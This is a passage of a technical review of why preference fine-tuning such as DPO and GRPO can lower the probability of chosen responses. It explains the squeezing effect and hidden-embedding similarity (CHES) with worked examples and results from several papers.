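$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error of this approximation shrinks with the square of $\eta$.

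The residual $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores. In supervised fine-tuning it equals the current prediction minus the target, so it is large when the prediction is far from the target. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the scores at the two prompts depend on the parameters, which determines how much of a change at $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$. The factor $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the current prediction at $x_o$. It subtracts the average score change, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, from each token's score change. In a small step, a token therefore gains probability only if the change in its score exceeds that average.

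Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. A gradient step on an image of a 4 makes "4" more likely for other images of a 4. It also makes "4" more likely for images of a 9, which look similar, and has little effect on images that look very different.

For longer texts, the place of the prompt is taken by the prompt plus the response so far, and the contributions of all positions in the training response add up. DPO has one term for each response of the pair, with opposite signs:

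$$\Delta\log\pi \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\big(\mathcal{K}^+\mathcal{G}^+ - \mathcal{K}^-\mathcal{G}^-\big), \qquad \mathcal{G}^{\pm} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\big(\pi - e_{y^\pm}\big)$$

Here $e_{y^\pm}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token of the chosen or rejected response and zeros elsewhere. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ shrinks as the margin widens, but only slowly when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 10 means the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 22,000, but the weight has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. DPO therefore keeps pushing down rejected responses long after they have become very unlikely.

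To add up the effects of many steps, the analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for the digits. For language models, computing the full kernel takes too much computing power, so they tracked a lower bound on it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland isolate the downward push in a simple setting. The response is a single token, training changes only the network's last layer, and the features that feed into that layer stay fixed. The kernel then reduces to a constant, which we can fold into the step size $\eta$. If $p_v$ is the current probability of token $v$, a downward push on token $r$ changes the token scores by

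$$\Delta s_v = \eta\, p_v \;\;\text{for } v \ne r, \qquad \Delta s_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r)$$

Each of the other tokens' scores rises by an amount proportional to that token's probability, so the odds of a likely token over an unlikely one grow. Proportional substitution would require all the other scores to rise by the same amount.

For any starting distribution, token $r$ loses probability because its score is the only one that falls, and the likeliest of the remaining tokens gains probability because no other score rises by more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

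What happens to the tokens in between depends on the distribution. For a small step, expanding the softmax shows that token $v$ gains exactly when

$$p_v > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_r$$

The sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It is close to zero when the distribution is flat and close to one when a single token dominates. This rule reproduces the three trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. Likely tokens tend to gain probability while unlikely ones lose it. A more peaked distribution raises the threshold, until only the most likely token can exceed it. The threshold is also higher when the penalised token was already unlikely, because subtracting $p_r$ then lowers it less.

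They also ran the calculation numerically with 50 options. When they pushed down one option in a flat distribution, the others all gained about equally. In a peaked distribution, pushing down the most likely option moved its probability to the next three most likely. When they instead pushed down an option with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, the most likely option rose sharply and all the others fell, including those three.

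### One step by hand

In an example with four options, the most likely response has probability 0.60, another has 0.25, the chosen response has 0.10 and the rejected response has 0.05. A gradient step of size 1, aimed only at making the rejected response less likely, raises the scores of the first three by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 and lowers the score of the rejected response by 0.95. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019. Dividing these by their sum, 1.544, gives the new probabilities.

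| | Likeliest | Other | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After one downward push on the rejected response | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Proportional substitution for the same cut | 0.624 | 0.260 | 0.104 | 0.013 |
| After three downward pushes | 0.895 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

The chosen response loses more than a quarter of its probability even though nothing pushed it down. The odds of the most likely option over the other untouched option rise from 2.4 to 3.4. Proportional substitution would have left them at 2.4.

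The rejected response lost 0.037 in probability and the most likely option gained 0.108, a diversion ratio of about 2.9. The other two options had ratios of −1.1 and −0.8. None of these ratios is possible in a random utility model. Most of the gain came from the other two options, which the step did not target. At the third step, the rejected response had almost no probability left and lost only 0.002, but the most likely option gained another 0.085.

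### The upward push on the chosen response

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which on its own has the opposite effect. It raises the chosen response's score by 0.90 and lowers every other score by that option's probability, so the likeliest option's score falls the most.

| Push, from the same start | Likeliest | Other | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response up | 0.403 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.058 |
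| Chosen response up and rejected response down | 0.526 | 0.219 | 0.238 | 0.016 |

When both pushes act at the same position, the terms proportional to probability cancel. The chosen response's score rises by 1, the rejected response's score falls by 1, and the other scores don't change. The squeezing effect disappears, and the odds between the other two options remain 2.4 to 1.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the texts before the two tokens are dissimilar, as they may become once the responses have diverged. At a position in the rejected response, the downward push then acts directly, while the upward push arrives only through the kernel and may be much weaker. With the same four probabilities as before, if a fifth of the upward push arrives, the likeliest option rises to 0.680 and the chosen one falls to 0.093. If half arrives,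 the chosen option rises to 0.135. In this example, the chosen option's probability stays the same when about 26% of the upward push arrives.

### Tracking responses during training

To test the account on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 training examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they collected other kinds of responses and tracked the average log-probability of each kind during training. Some were ChatGPT rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses that kept either the meaning or only the format. Others included preferred answers to different prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

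Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, used as a comparison, made those responses steadily more likely. Rewordings of them became slightly more likely and then less likely, because the upward push weakened as the model learned the targets, while the probabilities of all responses still had to sum to one. Sequences of shuffled words became less likely from the start. Preferred answers to other training prompts kept becoming more likely even when paired with the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

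Under DPO, the order of the curves matched the kernel's predictions. Rewordings of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response, and rewordings of the rejected response fell more slowly than the rejected response. Rewordings of the rejected response also fell faster than those of the chosen one. These differences added to a general decline in which even unrelated sentences became less likely, much faster than in supervised training with a similar learning rate.

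To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in each chosen response, whether or not the response used that token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. The chosen responses had gained less during supervised training, when their log-probability rose from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that the distribution became more peaked. It also helps show where the chosen response lost probability. Positions where the chosen response uses the most likely token contribute equally to both sums, so the growing gap between the sums must come from positions where it uses a different token. However, the sum over the most likely tokens is not the log-probability of any actual response, because the measurement returns to the chosen text after each position. It therefore cannot show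 whether following the model's most likely tokens would have led to a good answer.

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO after zero, one and ten passes of supervised training, and the tracked responses lost probability faster after longer training. This fits the trends, since longer training on the chosen responses makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. It is weaker evidence for squeezing in particular, because responses that the reference model imitates well must lose log-probability on average whenever the policy changes.

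Squeezing may also explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training. Once a phrase has appeared, repeating it can be the most likely continuation, and a more peaked distribution makes the model less likely to stop. Ren and Sutherland show examples of such repetition, but they present squeezing as a plausible explanation and do not measure how often the repetition occurs.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

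If pushing down an unlikely response causes the problem, making that response more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore changed the supervised phase so that the model learns to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, and then ran DPO as usual. This teaches the model answers that people liked less, but those answers are often reasonable, and DPO makes them less likely afterwards.

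The example with four options shows why this could work. Suppose the supervised phase has moved the probabilities to 0.35 for the formerly dominant option, 0.15 for the other one, and 0.25 each for the chosen and rejected responses. One downward push on the rejected response now lowers its probability to 0.106 and raises the formerly dominant option to 0.447, the other option to 0.157, and the chosen response to 0.289.

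The test compared two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B trained on Anthropic-HH, each with two passes of supervised training and then up to six of DPO. Before DPO, one version learned both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the other learned only the chosen ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared their answers to about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the win rate of the version trained on both kinds of response.

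| Passes of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it, as the theory predicts. The probability of the tracked responses also fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less. The size of the benefit differed between the two judges, though, and with Claude as the judge it was almost zero after two passes. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with the new method, so the win rates may understate the gain. But the new method also doubles the number of supervised examples, which could account for part of the improvement.

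### Changing or separating the two pushes

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse the same setting with fixed features and describe squeezing in terms of curvature. In ordinary supervised learning, a gradient step shrinks the residual, the gap between prediction and target, and shrinks it fastest in directions where the loss curves strongly. Pushing a response's probability down reverses the sign of the step, so the residual grows fastest in those same directions. In the four-option example, the direction of greatest curvature mainly shifts probability between the two likeliest options, which helps explain why pushing down the rejected response changes their probabilities so much.

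To counter squeezing, Luo and colleagues adapt sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at slightly shifted parameters instead of the current ones. The usual version would make squeezing worse for the rejected response, so they reverse the shift when lowering that response's probability. They tested the method with GPT-2 on comparisons of web-based answers and with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. In both cases, it raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. Slower training overall could explain the last two changes but not the first.

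In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026, revised from a December 2025 version), Wang, Wang and colleagues question whether the effect of single steps persists over a whole run. Log-probability curves show the combined effect of the upward and downward halves of the DPO loss, so the team devised a way to separate them. They first train a model to the end and record its greedy responses to held-out prompts, in which it always takes the likeliest next token. They then return to earlier checkpoints, compute at each one the direction that would make those final responses more likely, and check whether each half of the loss points towards or away from it.

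Training that consisted only of downward pushes moved Llama models steadily towards their final responses, as Ren and Sutherland's theory suggests. But when Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, the upward half of the update accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses on similar prompts, and the downward half had no clear effect of this sort. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, which was not in the training data, the upward half contributed more to this movement early in training and the downward half contributed more later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late switch.

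These results limit how much the squeezing account can explain, but they don't refute its arithmetic. The late switch fits the account, since rejected responses are less likely by then and pushing them down should squeeze more. But if squeezing were the main influence on what a DPO model finally answers, the downward half should have pointed towards those answers on familiar prompts too. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-ups, since Wang and colleagues tuned their runs for stability, while Ren and Sutherland followed some of theirs for eight passes over a small dataset. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the downward half early in training lowered the win rate, so the downward half seems to help even while it points away from the final responses.

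### Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Downward pushes are also common when models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on correct solutions and others only on wrong ones. They report Pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. AIME is a harder competition. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method that trains on both correct and wrong solutions and scores each one against the average for the same problem.

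| Training signal | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalising only wrong solutions, without rewarding correct ones, improved first attempts almost as much as GRPO did. It also preserved the variety that makes many attempts useful, whereas rewarding correct solutions reduced it. A mixture that gave correct solutions a tenth of the usual weight did well on both measures, scoring 76.6 on MATH with one attempt and 96.7 with many.

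The mechanism is close to the one Ren and Sutherland describe. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, a penalty raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, just as in the squeezing effect. But here the penalty falls on wrong solutions that the model itself produced, so the penalised tokens tend to be likely ones. In the four-option example, a push against the option with probability 0.60 gives 0.454, 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059, and all three others gain. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, rises from 1.03 to 1.15, whereas the push against the rejected response lowered it to 0.81. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that entropy stayed near its starting level when they penalised only wrong solutions.

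In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO sometimes barely raises the probability of correct solutions, or even lowers it, although it trains on responses sampled from the model. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. For each problem, they started from the same model, took one GRPO step on eight of its solutions and measured how the probability of the correct ones changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct solutions became less likely for many of the problems. Without the penalties on incorrect solutions, the gains were mostly much larger.

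The wrong solutions to the affected problems were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Penalizing such a solution also penalizes the correct steps in it, so Deng and colleagues removed or reduced the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm to correct solutions. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 41.9, while dropping all penalties lowered it to 39.8. These differences are small, and on two of the benchmarks a single question counts for 2.5 points or more, but the results agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties are useful overall.

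*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. By its theorem, correct actions gain less probability, or lose it, when the wrong responses are unlikely or resemble the correct ones. The result about unlikely responses parallels the third trend of the squeezing effect. It differs from Zhu and colleagues' formula, in which penalties on unlikely tokens cause small updates, because the two analyses use different losses. Zhu and colleagues differentiate the token's probability, which is tiny for an unlikely token, while the GRPO analysis differentiates its logarithm. Under GRPO, an unlikely token is rarely sampled, but when it is, it receives a nearly full-size update.

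Wang and colleagues add that, in GRPO and the related method PPO, the downward pushes mostly pointed away from the model's final responses throughout training. They suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives.

### When the likeliest response is a good one

The squeezing effect favors responses that are already likely, whether or not they are good. This worked well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments because the untrained model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Good solutions were among the plausible alternatives, so reducing the probability of errors raised theirs. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for models that already know the task well.

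In the earlier example of a harmful request, the effect of squeezing depends on the reference model's starting probabilities. A, B and C are refusals with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and D complies with probability 0.30. After a single downward push on B alone, with a step size of 1, 77% of the probability B loses goes to refusal A and 29% goes to D, while C also loses a little. Proportional substitution would have sent 37.5% to D, so squeezing makes the outcome safer here. If the reference model instead gave D 0.40 and A 0.30, the same push would send 77% to D. Squeezing tends to strengthen the reference model's existing tendencies, which helps when training only needs to refine them but hurts when it is meant to replace them.

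The mechanism can harm even a model that usually responds well, because it acts on individual tokens. The most likely next token may begin a good response, a bad one or a stock phrase, and choosing the most likely token at every position doesn't necessarily produce the most likely response or the best one.

### What the fixed-feature proof leaves out

The two guarantees hold for a single downward push on one token with fixed features. In a DPO run, each position of the chosen response also receives a direct upward push, while the squeezing from the rejected response reaches it through the kernel. For the chosen response to become less likely, the influences from other positions and other pairs must outweigh that direct push. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), applies the same three-factor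 analysis to GRPO and attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent". Its language-model experiments use only medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The simple calculation predicts that the chosen response gains probability when both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, because the two pushes act at the same position and the squeezing cancels. Yet Razin and colleagues observed the chosen response's probability fall when training on one prompt with one-token responses. Real training also changes the hidden embedding, and each token's score changes according to how well the embedding's movement lines up with that token's output vector. A token that was very unlikely before can then gain as much as the likeliest one.

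## The view that similarity inside the model decides what rises

Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in a setting where the model's features are fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, DPO on a single pair of one-token responses cannot lower the chosen token's probability. They therefore attribute the drops they observed to changes in the hidden embeddings.

### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

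The score of a token $z$ is the inner product of the hidden embedding $h$ of the text so far and the token's unembedding $W_z$, a vector of the same length that does not depend on the context:

$$s_z = \langle W_z, h\rangle$$

The inner product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones.

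If training moves the hidden embedding by $\delta$, the score of $z$ changes by $\langle W_z, \delta\rangle$, and the log-odds between tokens $u$ and $v$ change by $\langle W_u - W_v, \delta\rangle$. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the same identity to study how the two likeliest next tokens differ. In DPO on one pair of single tokens, the direction that widens the margin fastest is the difference of their unembeddings, $W_+ - W_-$, so the hidden embedding moves that way and each token's score changes in proportion to

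$$\langle W_z,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

which we can call the token's alignment. The chosen token's alignment exceeds the rejected token's by the squared length of $W_+ - W_-$, so the margin grows. Both alignments can still be negative.

### The terms that lower the chosen token

Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding of every text and all the unembeddings as free parameters, and they follow training in infinitely small steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

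$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) = w\Big[\,m - (1-\pi_+ + \pi_-)\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\pi_z\,\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big]$$

where $\pi_+$, $\pi_-$ and $\pi_z$ are the current probabilities and $w$ is a positive weight from the loss. The term $m$ collects squared lengths of vectors and is never negative, so only the other two terms can lower the chosen token. One is large when the chosen and rejected unembeddings point the same way, as they might for two words with similar meanings. The other is large when tokens that the model already finds likely have a high alignment.

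For any other token $z$, the rate is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x) = w\big[\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle + c\big]$$

and $c$ is the same for all of them. The odds between two unseen tokens therefore shift towards the one with the higher alignment, however likely or unlikely it was before. Under the squeezing effect, by contrast, the shift favours tokens that were already likely. Proportional substitution is the special case in which all unseen tokens have the same alignment.

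### No, Never and Yes in two dimensions

Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but an invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. Let the unembeddings be $(-1, 2)$ for "No", $(-2, 2.2)$ for "Never" and $(1.5, 0.5)$ for "Yes", and keep them fixed. A labeller prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between the two is $(1, -0.2)$, which gives these alignments:

- "No": $-1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-0.2) = -1.4$
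- "Never": $-2 \times 1 + 2.2 \times (-0.2) = -2.44$
- "Yes": $1.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 1.4$

The first coordinate is strongly negative for both "No" and "Never", and more so for "Never". Increasing the first coordinate of the hidden embedding is the quickest way to separate them, but it lowers both scores and raises the score of "Yes".

If the hidden embedding starts at $(1.6, 3.6)$, the probabilities change as follows when it moves by half the difference and then by the full difference.

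| Movement of the hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Half the difference | 0.445 | 0.11 | 0.445 | 4.1 |
| The full difference | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 6.8 |

The model has learned the labeller's preference, since "No" is now almost seven times as likely as "Never", but its usual answer has become "Yes". DPO's implicit reward under the final policy is $2.8\beta$ higher for "Yes" than for "No", although nobody compared the two.

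The result depends on which word the labeller preferred, as well as on how similar the two words are. If the labeller had preferred "Never" to "No", the hidden embedding would have moved the other way. At the start of training, both words would have gained probability, "Never" faster than "No", while "Yes" lost it.

If the unembeddings could move as well, the chosen token would get a direct upward push that grows with the squared length of the hidden embedding, which here is about 15.5. If both kinds of vector moved at the same rate, this push would easily outweigh the fall, and "No" would become more likely. But in a real network, one update changes the hidden embedding through all the layers beneath it, so the embedding may move much further than a single free vector would. The theory describes both effects, but finding out which is stronger in a given model requires measurement.

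### Training on one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested single-token training on three open models. They used 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking the model whether it would make a given statement about whether the ends justify the means. They first briefly fine-tuned the models, with supervision, to answer in one word. The answer was "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" for statements typical of someone who believes the ends do justify the means, and a word such as "Yes" or "Sure" for the rest. For each pair of words, they then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeated this with ten prompts, and excluded runs in which the loss ever rose.

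The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability and the notable tokens that gained probability. Versions of a word that differ only in capitalization or a leading space are separate tokens.

| Model | Preference | Fall of the chosen token | Gains by similar tokens | Gains by other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
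| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

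Tokens with a different meaning from the chosen word gained probability only when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, as the theory suggests. When the two words were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", other spellings of the chosen word gained probability instead.

The shift to the opposite meaning was clearest in OLMo-1B. Five steps of training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raised "Yes" by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three largest gainers in all eight retained runs. The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each reached the top three in only one of five runs, and in Gemma-2B "Yeah" did so in one of ten.

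The shift was also temporary in OLMo-1B. By step 25 the token with the largest gain was "no" with a space in front, up by 0.90, and at step 100 this token and its capitalised form had together gained 0.84. Probability had shifted from one spelling of "no" to "yes", and then to another spelling of "no". The alignment rule could explain this sequence. A token that starts at a probability of 0.1 with an alignment of 1 gains a lot early on, while one that starts at 0.0001 with an alignment of 3 is still too rare to matter. But the ratio of the rarer token's probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4 with every unit of movement, so the rarer token becomes the more probable of the two after about 3.5 units.

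The falls in the table are the largest drops between any two training steps, not between the first step and the last. In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended well above its starting probability, with average gains from 0.18 for "Yes" in OLMo-1B to 0.86 for "Sure" in Llama-3-8B. Those runs did not end in likelihood displacement by the usual definition, which compares the model before and after training. The exceptions were "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B, where most of the probability had moved to other spellings of the chosen word.

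Without the supervised phase, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to almost zero at one point. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" still raised the probability of "Yes" early in training, by 0.40 on average in seven of ten runs, but OLMo-1B no longer shifted to the opposite meaning. IPO, the variant with a squared loss, also raised the probability of "Yes" in OLMo-1B before a form of "no" replaced it.

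To explain why gains can go to unrelated words, Razin and colleagues split the difference $W_+ - W_-$ into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six settings. It was most dominant for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, where its length was 3.14 and the parallel part's was 0.16, and least dominant for "Sure" and "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, where the lengths were 0.71 and 0.67. A long perpendicular part means that much of the movement is unrelated to the chosen word, so tokens far from it in meaning can have a high alignment, though the lengths don't show that they do. The ratio of the two lengths also doesn't predict the size of the fall, which was smallest where the perpendicular part was most dominant. A more direct test would rank all tokens by alignment before training and check whether the highest-ranked tokens are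 the ones that gain.

### From single tokens to whole responses

A long response has a hidden embedding at every position, and all positions share the same unembeddings. When training lowers the probability of a rejected token at one position, it changes the unembeddings in proportion to the hidden embedding there. This changes the scores at any other position whose hidden embedding has a nonzero inner product with the first. Razin and colleagues show that, besides the terms for single tokens, the chosen response's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

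$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The first sum measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The second measures how much raising the probability of each token in the chosen response also raises that of the others.

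The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and compare the model's prediction errors at two positions. Each error is a vector with a 1 for the token in the text, minus the predicted probabilities, and the coefficient is the inner product of the two errors. If both positions have the same token and the model gives it little probability, the coefficient is close to 1. The coefficient can also be positive when the tokens differ. For example, if the model gives 0.8 to some third token at both positions and almost nothing to the tokens in the texts, the coefficient is about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Pushing down the rejected token raises the third token at the same position, as in the squeezing effect, and because the hidden embeddings are similar, the third token also rises at the position in the chosen response. The two explanations therefore overlap for long texts.

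Computing all the coefficients for a large dataset would be laborious. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set every coefficient to 1. What remains is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

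A higher score means the model represents the two responses in a pair as more alike, and it predicts a larger fall in likelihood. The score depends on the model as well as the pair, because another model would produce different hidden embeddings for the same texts.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* extends the theorem to GRPO. Deng and colleagues keep the coefficients instead of setting them to 1, so they can calculate how much each token of a wrong solution lowers the probability of the correct ones, while CHES gives only one number per pair. Using a different approach, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that the chosen response can lose probability when it resembles the rejected one. In the run it plots, the chosen response's probability rises slowly at first and then falls, while the rejected response's probability falls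 throughout.

Pairs for other prompts matter too. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that a second prompt's pair pushes the first prompt's chosen token up or down according to the sign of

$$\mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^-\mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+\mid x)$$

where $\tilde y^+$ and $\tilde y^-$ are the second prompt's chosen and rejected tokens, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. This holds when the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, as all of those in the Persona experiment did. A negative sign is unsurprising when one prompt's chosen token is the other's rejected token, but it can also occur without such a conflict. Suppose "No" is the right answer to the first prompt, where the model gives "Yes" 0.20 and "Never" 0.05. A second prompt with a preference for "Yes" over "Never" contributes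 $0.05 - 0.20 = -0.15$, so it lowers "No" on the first prompt and favours "Yes". This may be part of the reason why Tajwar and colleagues saw both probabilities fall as they added prompts to their toy problem.

### Testing the CHES score

If the theory is right, pairs with high CHES scores should cause the largest falls. Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm. They took five subsets of 512 pairs from each dataset, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one pass and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

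The ranking was perfect for Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets at higher percentiles and gained probability in the lowest subsets. Tests with AlpacaFarm, OLMo-1B and IPO gave similar results.

For comparison, they formed subsets by edit distance, which *Smaug* had earlier suggested as a cause, and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs. The chosen responses gained probability in almost all of these subsets, and the few losses were small. This suggests that, in a single pass over ordinary data, a minority of pairs causes most of the displacement, and that sharing many words does not make a pair harmful.

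CHES depends strongly on length, which weakens the test. In Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, length alone would determine the score, and a pair with $n_+$ chosen tokens and $n_-$ rejected tokens would score $n_+(n_- - n_+)$. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and swapping them would give −20,000.

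The highest- and lowest-scoring pairs fit this pattern. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two fishtail braid tutorials, a chosen one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of a 508-token crab bisque recipe and a 16-token reply that contains no recipe.

Length may itself cause displacement, since a longer rejected response applies more downward pushes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* describes a search agent's wrong answer that was longer and less likely than the correct one, and the penalties on its many tokens added up. Another of the paper's cases fits similarity better, since the wrong answer was almost identical to the correct one in embedding space. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with length alone in the percentile test, so the success of CHES there doesn't show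 how much the content of the responses contributes. They also define a version of CHES that divides each term by the number of tokens involved, and use it to filter data in a later experiment on refusals.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing pairs with high CHES scores makes a better assistant. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Plain DPO won 16.8% of comparisons. The win rate fell to 13.9% when CHES filtering kept 90% of the pairs, and to 11.9% when it kept half. Computing the scores took 50 minutes on eight processors, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

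This counts against CHES as a general filter, but it doesn't test the claim that high scores predict falling probabilities, because a win rate doesn't show which responses lost probability. On general requests, much of the displacement may be harmless, and the removed pairs may have taught the model something useful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* likewise objects that filtering discards useful comparisons. It identifies difficult pairs by how close the two responses are in likelihood, rather than by CHES.

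Pang, Zhu and colleagues also found that pairs with nearly equal quality ratings did not have the most similar embeddings. If anything, their embeddings were less similar. The embeddings came from a separate model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to CHES, but it is a reason not to assume that responses similar in quality are also similar inside the model.

### Falling together instead of replacing each other

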